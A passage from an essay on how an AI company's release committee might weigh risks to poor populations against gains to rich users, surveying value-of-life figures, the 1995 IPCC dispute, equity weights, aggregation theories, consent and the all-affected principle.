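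Experiments about saving human lives are closer to a committee's work. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that participants responded to the share of people saved and largely ignored the number. Students rated a clean-water programme that would save 4,500 lives in a Rwandan refugee camp as more valuable when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another part of the study, participants stated how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

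Almost any harm looks negligible when presented as a share of the world's population. A fault that kills 80,000 people, for example, kills 0.001% of humanity. A committee that wants its members to care about people everywhere should therefore ask staff for counts as well as percentages.

Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll argue that compassion can even shrink as the number of people in need grows. In one of their experiments with Ellen Peters, Swedish students could make real donations, from money they had earned, to a hungry girl, a hungry boy, or both children. Students gave less to the pair than to either child alone, and felt less good about giving. Slovic, Västfjäll and colleagues (2017) also studied donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. In the week after newspapers printed the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian boy, the daily number of donations was more than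 100 times higher than in the week before. Hundreds of thousands of deaths in the war had not caused a similar rise, and the surge faded within weeks.

Later work supports the finding that people tend to neglect numbers when they donate, but makes it less certain that a story about one person always raises more than a statistic. Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 2,045 people, using a technique meant to make donors attend to numbers by asking what they would give to help one person and then what they would give to help the whole group. The technique raised donations, but people still didn't offer more for larger groups. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a famous study in which donors had given about twice as much after reading about one named girl as after reading statistics about millions. With 1,004 participants, they found no difference.

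Officials are somewhat more sensitive than the public to how much good a programme does, but still not very sensitive. In "Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact" (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US government staff to value public programmes that differed in impact. The elasticity of their valuations with respect to impact was about a third, which means that a programme with ten times the impact seemed only about twice as valuable. For the general public it was about a fifth. Showing officials two programmes side by side, or converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person helped, raised their figure to roughly a half, so that ten times the impact seemed worth about three times as much.

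There is little direct evidence on whether discussion helps a group judge harm to very large numbers of people better than its members would alone. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed research on other biases and found that discussion sometimes reduces a bias and sometimes makes it worse, depending on the task and how the group reaches its decision. If most committee members start out insensitive to differences between large numbers, discussion may just make them more confident in their initial reaction.

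Comparing releases is probably the more reliable remedy, and it takes almost no extra work. When staff present the risks of a release, they can put them beside the risks of an earlier one, using the same units for expected deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of each safeguard per death prevented. The comparison matters most above the legal cut-offs. Under SB 53, a risk to 60 people and a risk to six million are both "catastrophic", and a committee that sees only that word has no reason to spend more on preventing the second.

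## Weighing gains and losses in different populations

Even a committee that counts everyone and has decent estimates of the harm must decide how to weigh a small gain to many people in rich countries against a grave risk to fewer people in poor ones. Koessler and colleagues list weighing harms and benefits among the value judgments behind any risk threshold. Economists and philosophers have proposed several methods for doing this, which often give opposite answers.

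In an invented case, a company has finished a model and can release it today or spend six months making it harder to misuse. If it releases the model today, 200 million people in rich countries, with incomes of $80,000, each gain $15 from having it six months sooner, or $3 billion in total. But criminals also use it to attack hospitals and water systems in poor countries, where 20 million people with incomes of $2,000 each face an extra one-in-50,000 chance of dying. About 400 of them die, and waiting would prevent all of these deaths.

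### Adding up the money

The simplest method is to convert all gains and losses into dollars and add them up. For deaths, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $10 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $1 million. American regulators use figures somewhat above $10 million.

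People with little money can't pay much for anything, including safety, so the value of a statistical life is lower in poor countries. If that value rises in proportion to income and is $10 million at an income of $80,000, it is $250,000 at an income of $2,000. The 400 deaths are then valued at $100 million and the gains are 30 times larger, so by this calculation the company should release the model today.

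The usual justification is the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. The users could easily compensate the losers by giving up $1 each, so the change passes. Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy*, set out Amartya Sen's objection to the test. If the winners do pay, everyone gains and the test is unnecessary. If they don't, the policy makes some people suffer for the benefit of others, and the fact that the winners could have paid doesn't help the losers.

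Defenders reply that governments can correct the distribution through taxes and benefits, so each project can aim for the largest total. This works tolerably well within one country, but no tax system transfers money from American users to Malawian patients. The United Nations' climate panel conceded in 1995 that separating efficiency from fairness is valid for policy only if institutions for redistribution exist or can be created. By then, its economists were already bitterly disputing what monetary value to assign to a human life.

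### The dispute over the 1995 climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. For its second major report, a team including David Pearce, an economist at University College London, estimated the damage that warming would do, including deaths. A journalist with the same surname, Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that the team valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones, a ratio of 15. (The ratio of ten that people often quote fits an earlier study by the economist Samuel Fankhauser, who used $1.5 million and $150,000.)

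Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner at the Global Commons Institute in London, said the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2%. Governments could have concluded from these figures that letting the planet warm was cheaper. David Pearce denied that his work was a case for inaction and said he had often called for action.

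India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". In Geneva in July 1995, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter and asked for every life to be given the same value, preferably the higher one. David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". He told Times Higher Education that the report reflected how people value risks, which depends partly on their income, and that if everyone counted equally, we "would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving".

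He had a point about spending within a country. If Malawi's government spent $10 million to prevent one death at a road junction, it would have less for vaccines that could prevent hundreds. But Michael Grubb, another IPCC author, later argued that this logic fails when some countries inflict damage on others. A tight budget gives Malawi a reason to buy the cheapest safety measures first, but it doesn't entitle a foreign polluter to place a low value on Malawian deaths. *Philosophy protects the climate* (Broome, 2025) describes emissions as an injustice because the people who benefit are mostly rich, while those harmed are mostly poor and contribute little to the emissions. The hypothetical release has the same pattern.

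In October 1995, governments meeting in Montreal approved the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, which acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. It also explained that using the global average value for everyone could leave the total damage unchanged, while using the rich-country value would increase it several times. That December, a British minister told Parliament that the summary already reflected reservations about valuing lives differently in different countries (Hansard, 1995).

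Suppose warming kills one person in a rich country and nine in poor ones. If the death in the rich country is valued at $1.5 million and the others at $100,000 each, the total is $2.4 million. Valuing every death at the average, $240,000, doesn't change the total, but valuing every death at the rich-country figure raises it to $15 million. David Pearce could therefore say that equal values would hardly affect his conclusions, and his critics could say that equal values would reverse them, because he was using the average and they were using the rich-country figure.

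Analysts later moved partway toward the critics' position. According to *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's 2001 report, many analysts found it unacceptable to use different values for different countries when assessing an international policy, so they applied one average value to every country. One estimate of that average was about 1 million euros. The IPCC (2007) said the 2001 report had recommended uniform weights "in order to treat all human beings as equal".

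But in its 2023 estimates, the US Environmental Protection Agency again let the value of a life vary with income. Guerriero and colleagues cite a calculation in which this approach counts one death in Ireland the same as 76 deaths in Niger. In the same calculation, giving every life the same value raises the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide from $237 to $380.

### One value for every life

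A committee that values all lives equally still has to choose the value. At the rich-country figure of $10 million per life, the 400 deaths in the example cost $4 billion, which is more than the $3 billion gain, so the company should wait. If average world income is $16,000, the corresponding value of a life is $2 million. The deaths then cost $800 million, which is less than the gain, so the company should release.

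Using the higher figure of $10 million a life can override poor people's own priorities. Suppose the model would also give each of the 20 million people at risk a benefit worth $10, such as advice on crops. They value avoiding a one-in-50,000 chance of death at $5 each, so each would gain $5 on balance. At the higher figure, the deaths would count as a $4 billion loss against total gains of $3.2 billion, so the committee would reject a trade that the people at risk would accept.

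A defender could reply that the high value is meant to stop outsiders from imposing risks cheaply, not to stop poor people from accepting risks for their own benefit. This reply is reasonable, but it calls for a method that gives extra weight to poor people's gains as well as their losses.

### Equity weights

An equity weight does this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a number that depends on income:

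weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) expresses aversion to inequality. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same. If it is 1, losing 5% of one's income counts the same for everyone, and higher values favour the poor more strongly. The usual reason for the weights is that an extra dollar does more for a poorer person.

If the reference income is $80,000 and the power is 1, a person with an income of $2,000 gets a weight of 80,000 ÷ 2,000 = 40, so a $100 loss to them counts as $4,000. A $1,000 gain to someone with an income of $80,000 has a weight of 1 and counts as $1,000. The loss counts four times as much as the gain because it is 5% of the first person's income, while the gain is 1.25% of the second's.

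The reference income doesn't have to be $80,000. If it is $16,000, the loss counts as $800 and the gain as $200, so the ratio is still four to one. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) compare choosing a reference income to choosing a unit, which cannot change the verdict as long as every cost and benefit uses the same one. The previous calculation broke this rule by valuing a life at $2 million, which adjusted the deaths to average world income but left the users' gains in ordinary dollars. With the same adjustment, the $3 billion gain shrinks to $600 million, less than the $800 million cost of the deaths, so the company should wait.

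Equity weights with a power of 1 raise the cost of the deaths from $100 million to $4 billion. Valuing each life at $10 million gives the same result, because the weight of 40 exactly cancels the fortyfold gap in the value of a life. But with these weights, a $10 benefit to each person at risk also counts as $8 billion in total, so the committee would approve the release that includes it.

Fixed dollar limits do not account for these differences. The $1 billion damage limit in California's law equals a year's income for 12,500 people who earn $80,000, or for 500,000 people who earn $2,000. An attack that destroyed $900 million of property in a country where people earn $2,000 a year could cost 450,000 people the equivalent of a year's income and still fall below the limit. If losses were weighted by income, with a power of 1 and a reference income of $80,000, losses in that country would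 reach the limit at $25 million.

The choice of power can change the result. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials use to compare present and future benefits, assumes a power of 1.0 and cites estimates up to 1.5. White House guidance from 2023 suggested 1.4, which would raise the weight at $2,000 from 40 to about 175. The invented release breaks even at a power of about 0.92, which is so close to 1 that a committee should not treat the result as firm.

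Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that no objective method exists for comparing people's wellbeing, so somebody has to choose the weights by judgment. Leaving the weights out, as some economists prefer for this reason, is also a judgment, because it amounts to setting the power to 0. It is a strange judgment, since few people believe that losing $100 is no worse for someone who lives on $2,000 a year than for someone who lives on $80,000.

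In 1978 the economist Arnold Harberger raised a harder problem, that weights can justify waste. With a weight of 40, a committee would approve a scheme that cost rich users $39 for every $1 that reached a poor person, though a cash gift would do far more good. This objection is strong when somebody is willing to make the gift. A company sometimes could, for instance by paying to protect the hospitals its model endangers. The objection is weaker when nobody will pay, because a gift that is never made doesn't help the people who lose.

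The formula also understates large losses, because each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. Suppose the call-centre worker in Manila earns $5,000 a year and is out of work for six months. Her weight is 16, so her $2,500 loss counts as $40,000 under the formula. Allowing for her growing hardship as the money runs out raises the figure to about $55,000.

Governments have rarely applied equity weights across borders. Germany uses them in its official estimate of climate damage, and Britain allows them in cost-benefit analysis. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) explores their use for British transport projects. Prest and colleagues found that applying the 2023 American guidance would have multiplied the social cost of carbon by nearly eight, because the median American is richer than about 90% of the world's people.

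No American agency had used such weights when Prest and colleagues wrote, and the White House has since withdrawn the guidance. President Trump has also directed agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations, according to *How Should We Value the Future?* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025). Guerriero and colleagues found that the share of studies of the social cost of carbon using equity weights also fell, from almost 40% in 2000–2005 to fewer than 5% in 2020–2025.

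### How AI's gains and losses fall across countries

Real forecasts of AI's economic effects are less lopsided than the invented release, but most also favour rich countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* projects that by 2040 AI could raise incomes by about 14% in high-income countries and 8% in low-income countries if the latter don't catch up technologically. If low-income countries halve the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely, their gain could rise to about 15%.

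These forecasts are rough. In January 2026 the IMF said AI might add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term. The forecasts may also be too low, because they all predate the much stronger models of late 2026.

Equity weights change how a committee reads such forecasts. A 14% rise is worth $11,200 a year to someone with $80,000, and an 8% rise is worth $160 to someone with $2,000. In unweighted money, the first gain is 70 times the second, and a committee would hardly notice whether poor countries got the technology. With a power of 1, gains count roughly by their percentage, so the poorer person's gain counts more than half as much as the richer person's. Equity weights therefore give more importance to the benefits lost when a useful model is kept from poor countries, as well as to harms to people there.

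The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that generative AI could affect 34% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, though many of those jobs will change rather than disappear. An office clerk in Germany is more likely to lose work to AI than a farmer in Malawi, but she also has unemployment insurance. Countries like the Philippines, which sell office work to richer ones, have many jobs that AI could affect and a weaker safety net.

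### Priority to the worse off

Equity weights assume that the same amount of money benefits rich people less than poor people. On Derek Parfit's *priority view*, set out in "Equality or Priority?" (1995), a benefit also matters more if the person receiving it is worse off. If a drug relieved the same amount of pain in two patients, the relief would count for more in the patient whose life had gone worse. Some safety rules have a similar effect. For example, according to Koessler and colleagues, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable people, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons.

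In the hypothetical release, the people who die start with the least and lose the most, so the priority view supports waiting more strongly than equity weights do. The priority view doesn't determine how much more strongly, because Parfit didn't specify how much extra weight the worse off should get.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve objected in 2009 that the priority view goes wrong when only one person is involved. In one example, a woman will soon develop either a slight or a severe disability, with equal odds. She can take one of two treatments now, each of which helps with only one of the disabilities, and she reasonably thinks they are equally good. Under the priority view, a doctor should choose the treatment for the severe disability, even though nobody else's interests are at stake.

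One answer is to give priority to the worse off only when different people's interests conflict. *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?* (Lange, 2016) examines such a restricted view, which requires a distribution to be justifiable to each person according to the strength of their claim. The release's gains and risks go to different people, so the objection doesn't apply.

### Small gains and grave losses

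Each method so far adds up small gains without limit. With equity weights and a power of 1, the committee should wait if 200 million users would each gain $15, but release if 270 million would, even though release would lead to the same 400 deaths in both cases. Many people find this hard to accept.

John Taurek's "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) rejects adding up different people's gains and losses altogether. Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would flip a coin, because no person stands to lose more than one life. On his view the committee should wait, since no user gains nearly as much as each victim loses. But he would also flip a coin between a safeguard that saved 400 people in Malawi and one that saved four in Ohio.

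Scanlon, who also compares losses person by person, avoids that result with a tie-breaking argument. If one life on each side balances, adding another life to either side must break the tie, because otherwise that person's life would make no difference to the decision. He still refuses to add up trivial annoyances. In his example, a television station should interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match to free a technician who is getting painful electric shocks, however many people are watching.

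Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, notes that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. He explains both judgments with a rule that adds up only the claims strong enough to be relevant. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, tests relevance by asking whether one could sympathise with a person who wanted to put their own claim ahead of the strongest competing one. Most people could sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of their legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would rather have $15 than save that life.

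Tomlin (2017) argues in *On Limited Aggregation* that views like this are inconsistent. Suppose a committee can protect either 100 people from losing a leg or many thousands from losing a finger, and that losing a finger is serious enough to weigh against losing a leg but not against dying. The committee protects the larger group because it has so many people. Now add to each group one person who would otherwise die. The lost fingers no longer count but the lost legs still do, so the committee switches to the smaller group, even though each group gained one person at the same risk.

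Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends Voorhoeve's approach. One possible reply to Tomlin is that what people can decently ask for depends on who else needs help, so adding a dying person does change the case. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, is less hopeful and finds that views of this kind face several problems involving large numbers. The rule is easier to defend in the invented release, where $15 is set against a life, than in cases with many grades of harm.

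A committee that follows Voorhoeve needs to know how the gains are distributed, because an average gain of $15 could include much larger gains for some users. If the model's medical advice saved the lives of 300 users and did nothing for the rest, the total gain would still be $3 billion, valuing each life at $10 million. Those 300 users' claims would be relevant, and the committee would be weighing 300 lives against 400.

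### Risks to people nobody can name

If a committee cannot add up small gains across people, no number of $15 gains can outweigh a death. Any product that billions of people use will kill someone, so the committee could approve almost nothing. Under the same rule, governments would have to ban cars.

Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) applies *contractualism* to risky acts. This theory, which Scanlon defends, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Frick argues that we should judge risky acts by comparing each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save them all but leaves each child with a limp. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a one in 1,000 chance of death.

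About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine. Someone who compares final outcomes must choose the first, because a limp is a much smaller loss than a death. Frick defends the second, since it gives every child the better prospect and the doctors can justify it to each of them.

In the invented release, each of the 20 million people faces a risk of death and gains nothing. By their own valuation, the risk costs each of them $5, which matters as much at their income as $200 does to someone with an income of $80,000. No user gains that much, so the committee should wait. But if each person at risk also gained $10, everyone would have better prospects with the release than without it. Frick's approach would then permit the release, although 400 people would still die.

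Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue against this kind of reasoning in "Decide as You Would with Full Information!" (2013). The committee knows that about 400 people will die, and it could not justify the release to them if it knew who they were. It seems odd that not knowing should make the release acceptable. Frick can reply that people have to justify their choices with the information they have, and that each child did have a better chance with the riskier vaccine.

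Frick also limits his own view by requiring each stage of a plan to be justifiable to everyone at the time it is carried out. This rules out a lottery that picks a few people for lethal medical experiments. Such a lottery might improve everyone's prospects in advance, but somebody would eventually have to kill a particular person who had every reason to refuse.

Frick's approach gives a committee a reason to find out who is in danger. Suppose nearly all the risk falls on 200,000 hospital patients who depend on machines. Each of them faces a one-in-500 chance of death. They value avoiding that risk at $500, so a $10 benefit is far too little to compensate them. The committee can't use an average over 20 million people to justify the release to these patients if a few calls to local hospitals would have identified them.

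### Where the verdicts part

| Method | The release as first described | If each person at risk also gains $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted money | Release | Release |
| Equal value per life, $2 million, other gains unweighted | Release | Release |
| Equal value per life, $10 million, other gains unweighted | Wait | Wait |
| Equity weights, power of 1 | Wait | Release |
| Priority to the worse off | Wait | Release, unless the priority is very strong |
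| Limits on adding, judged by final outcomes | Wait | Wait |
| Frick's comparison of prospects | Wait | Release, if the risk is evenly spread |

Only two of the methods support going ahead with the release as first described. Both give a dollar the same weight whether it goes to a rich user or a poor person, and both value each death at well below $10 million. Neither is a good guide when a company in a rich country puts people in poor countries at risk, because both depend on compensation that nobody has arranged, and users lose only six months' use of the model if the company waits.

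The disagreement is more serious when the people at risk also benefit. In that case, equity weights and Frick's approach seem more sensible than an outright refusal, which would leave 20 million poor people worse off by their own judgment. But both approaches are only as reliable as the committee's information about who benefits and who is at risk.

Sometimes the company can change the release instead of settling the argument. Suppose it could prevent 300 of the 400 deaths by spending $50 million on security for the hospitals and water systems. Even without equity weights, those deaths are valued at $75 million, so the spending is justified under every method in the table. With equity weights, the remaining 100 deaths would count as a $1 billion loss, and the release would pass. Under Frick's approach, the company would still have to wait unless the people at risk also gained something.

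## Consent, and a say for the people affected

In every method so far, the committee decides without asking the 20 million people at risk in the invented release, who appear only as numbers. In July 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar complaint about AI in general. United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* quotes him describing AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent".

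Consent can make a risk acceptable even when the odds stay the same. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak at a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-1,000 chance of death. Venting would cause ten expected deaths, compared with 0.9 from sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him. If the repairman volunteered, much of that objection would disappear.

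### Why nobody can ask everyone

A surgeon can explain an operation to a patient and accept a refusal. If a committee needed consent from everyone put at risk by a release, any one of them could stop it. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be about 20 refusals among 20 million people.

Hansson points out that such vetoes would block ordinary activities. You could forbid strangers to drive through your town, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal. Withholding a model also puts people at risk, such as the customers of a water utility that needs the model to find a flaw. If those people had a veto too, the company could neither release the model nor withhold it.

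Terms of service get consent only from users, who accept some risks, at least on paper, when they click "agree." A patient whose hospital loses its records to hackers has agreed to nothing, and she has no account to close if she wants to opt out.

A strict right not to face any risk from other people would also ban driving. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who believe in strong rights have no principled way to exempt risks below some probability, because they think that stealing even a penny violates a right. Hansson instead presumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it.

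### Hypothetical consent and compensation

One possible substitute for actual consent is *hypothetical consent*, the agreement people would give if someone could ask them under fair conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient. But unlike a company's committee, they are deciding for one patient, whose family may know her wishes, and they can't wait for her to wake up.

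For large groups, philosophers often imagine people choosing rules without knowing what place in society they will have. John Rawls thought they would choose basic institutions that make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average position. In the version of the release where each person at risk also gains $10, someone who averages would accept, since the risk costs only $5. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome would refuse, because a few hundred people die. Hansson objects that no single rule for decisions under risk has everyone's agreement. If everyone did follow the same rule, that rule alone would determine the decision, and the imagined consent would add nothing.

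Compensation at least gives people an actual benefit. The company could pay each of the 20 million people $5 in advance, for a total of $100 million, which is a thirtieth of the users' $3 billion gain. Paying afterwards would cost the same if each of the 400 bereaved families received $250,000. But money can't compensate the dead, and a family would have trouble proving that the attackers had used this model.

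Nozick also objected that if people don't consent and receive only enough to make up for the risk, whoever imposes it keeps the entire gain. If the company had needed their agreement, the people at risk could have bargained for a share. Splitting the remaining $2.9 billion evenly with the company would have given each of them another $72.50. The $5 price is also low only because they are poor, so a company that paid people what they themselves would accept for the risk would always find it cheapest to endanger the poor. Paying for hospital security is better than sending $5 because it prevents deaths, but the company still decides what the people it endangers need.

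### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson arrives at his own condition by correcting simpler ones. One would allow a risk whenever it brings a larger benefit to anyone, so a company could endanger patients in Malawi for the sake of users in America. Another would allow a risk only when it brings a larger benefit to the person exposed to it, which is too strict. Under that condition, a pedestrian could stop all traffic, because she gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive to work.

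People avoid this deadlock by exchanging risks. Each of us may drive, and in exchange we bear the danger of other people's driving. The risks can differ in kind. Someone may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, while people beside another factory bear the risk of making something she does use. Hansson therefore asks whether her exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

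A system could pass that test and still be unjust, for example if workers in dangerous jobs were barely better off than they would be outside society while a protected upper class took nearly all the benefits. Hansson therefore requires the system to be equitable, so that each person at risk gets a fair share of its advantages.

If the committee looks at the release alone, as first described, it fails this condition because the people at risk gain nothing from it. The company could reply that these people benefit from AI in other ways. Under the trade forecast in the previous section, AI might eventually add $160 a year to an income of $2,000, far more than the $5 cost of the risk, but it might add $11,200 to an income of $80,000. Hansson doesn't define a fair share and calls his proposal preliminary, so the committee would have to decide whether such a division is fair.

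A company could also easily abuse Hansson's condition by counting every future cure as part of the system to excuse any danger today. A committee should count only benefits that already reach the people at risk, or that somebody has firmly promised to deliver. With that limit, the condition is better than the other substitutes, because the company has to justify the risk to each person who bears it.

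Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, describes a quick check in which an analyst sorts people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. In the invented release, the hospital patients bear the risk but neither benefit nor decide, while the company does both. The company can improve the patients' position by sharing the benefits with them or giving them a part in the decision.

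### Goodin's argument for the all-affected principle

The all-affected principle supports giving the people affected by a decision a part in making it. Fung and Gray (2024) trace it in *The All-Affected Principle* to a maxim in Roman law that what touches everyone alike needs everyone's approval. Robert Goodin made the most influential modern argument for it in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). Lagerspetz (2015) reconstructs and criticises Goodin's argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*.

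Goodin begins by arguing that a democratic group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to decide who may vote, so it needs some other principle.

Goodin's next premise is that people should decide together when their interests depend on what the others do. National borders used to be a fair guide to who those people were. In a later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he argues that nearness mattered only because neighbours usually deal with each other more often, more deeply, more predictably and on more subjects than strangers do. Now that people can affect each other so much from far away, distance is a poor reason to exclude anyone from a decision.

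Who deserves a say depends on what "affected" means. Suppose that releasing a security model would endanger hospital patients, while withholding it would leave a water utility without a repair. If only the people actually affected deserve a say, then the patients deserve one if the company releases the model, and the utility's customers deserve one if it doesn't. The company couldn't tell whom to include until it had made the decision. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect, so both groups get a say.

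But somebody also chose which options to consider. The company could have spent the same money on a medical model for Malawi, so Malawians have an interest in that choice. Because almost any dollar or hour could be spent differently, Goodin concludes that, ideally, nearly everyone on Earth would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. He accepts that this is impractical and wants institutions that come as close to it as possible.

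Lagerspetz replies that the principle no longer helps with the problem it was meant to solve, because we still need boundaries and an ideal without them can't tell us where to draw them. If eight billion people can't vote on a release, it doesn't follow that 340 million Americans should, or that adding Canadians would be an improvement. A committee can sensibly stop at the second-to-last step of Goodin's argument and list the people whom each realistic option would affect, including doing nothing, without asking what else the company might have done with its money.

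Goodin also thinks that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz considers a vote by 1,000 affected people and a million unaffected people, and objects that real voters have prejudices and mistaken beliefs. Goodin's claim is doubtful even if the unaffected people do vote at random, because a gap of about 1,000 between the two sides is typical for a million random votes. Even if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, they would lose about one time in six.

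### A say in proportion to the stakes

People also have very different amounts at stake. If everyone had one vote on the invented release, 200 million users who stand to gain $15 would outvote 20 million people who might die. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving people power in proportion to their stakes, measured by how well their lives go rather than by money alone. They argue that equal votes show little respect for someone with a lot to lose if people with almost nothing at stake can overrule her. Proportional votes also give people more control over their own lives.

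Their other argument is mathematical. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests do under option x, and let f be a function that gives more importance to improvements for the worse off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of f(I) across all voters always wins.

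Suppose each person's stake is their gain or loss as a share of income. A user's $15 gain is about 0.019% of an $80,000 income, while a $5 loss for a person at risk is 0.25% of a $2,000 income. Each person at risk therefore gets about 13 times the weight of a user. Their 20 million votes count as about 267 million, against 200 million for the users, so the company waits. Equity weights with a power of 1 give the same result, as the theorem implies.

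The match also exposes a weakness, because whoever sets the voting weights must already know everyone's stakes and could work out the answer without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey respond that voting is valuable in itself because it recognises people as able to run their own lives. They admit that their principle isn't ready to use.

Angell and Huseby discuss Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's alternative in *The All Affected Principle*, which is to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they wish. A committee could try this with a public panel. If each member had 100 points to divide among ten questions about release policy, a nurse could put 80 on hospital security, and nobody would have to measure her stake. The panel would still need to include enough people like her.

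Some people, such as children and future generations, can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give their share of power to trustees who are likely to look after their interests. Lagerspetz says that a spokesperson for the unborn may improve a decision but doesn't make them participants in it, since they can't authorise anyone to speak for them. That seems right, and it partly applies to living people too. If a committee member speaks for Malawian patients without asking them, the member is at best their trustee, and the patients haven't participated in the decision.

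### Does a company owe outsiders a say?

Under a rival view, the *all-subjected principle*, only people whom a government can compel to obey should have a say. Olympe de Gouges used this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that women should be able to enter the legislature because they could be sent to the scaffold. An AI company has no such power over the call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to a chatbot, so she would not get a say under this principle.

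Defenders of the all-affected principle have two replies. First, states now claim power over many people abroad, for instance by prosecuting foreigners who plan terrorist attacks, so even the rival view would extend the vote beyond national borders. Second, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) argue in *Enfranchising all subjected* that being subject to a law is best understood as one way of being affected. Coercion still seems a stronger reason for an equal vote than a lost job does. But people who don't deserve a vote can still deserve a hearing, which is much easier for a company to grant.

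Another objection is that governments already speak for their people. A committee should consult governments for what they know and can do, but it shouldn't treat a minister's approval as the approval of everyone in the country. A health ministry, for example, knows which hospitals run vulnerable software and can order them to repair it, which no citizens' panel could do. But many governments are unelected, and some would welcome a model that helped them find their critics. Fung and Gray describe the political theorist Terry Macdonald's argument that local governments are often more beholden to multinational companies than to their own citizens. Macdonald concludes that affected communities may bypass those governments and take part directly in regulating the companies.

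Critics also say that a company is the wrong place for democracy. If OpenAI held a worldwide vote on a release, it would be acting like an unelected government, and it could ignore the result. The public also couldn't examine the evidence, because publishing a model's best attack methods would help attackers. Anna Stilz, another theorist whom Fung and Gray discuss, adds that companies and churches can legitimately run themselves without giving everyone a vote. She also doubts that votes protect minorities well, since a small group such as the Navajo can have too few votes to defend its interests.

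Stilz's point about minorities is the most important one for a committee. If 200,000 hospital patients face most of the danger, a majority of the world's population shouldn't be able to vote to remove their protection. The committee has to count harm to those patients in full, whatever a survey finds or an assembly decides.

The other objections would be stronger if public regulation worked across borders. Customers and employees who dislike a company can often leave it, but a patient who never used the model doesn't have that option. Fung and Gray compare the situation to living under kings. People who oppose monarchy can still ask what a king owes his subjects while he rules.

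Philanthropy can also affect people who have little say in it. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, in the book that Fung and Gray introduce, discuss the roughly $100 million that the Gates Foundation gave for AIDS treatment in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal deaths rose. Some critics think the better-paid AIDS work drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. People in Botswana had little opportunity to influence the foundation's decisions. Consulting them might not have prevented the rise in infant and maternal deaths, but local nurses might well have noticed their colleagues leaving before the foundation did.

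On balance, people whom a release could seriously harm have a strong claim to be heard and answered, but a weaker claim to vote on each release.

### Ways of giving people a say

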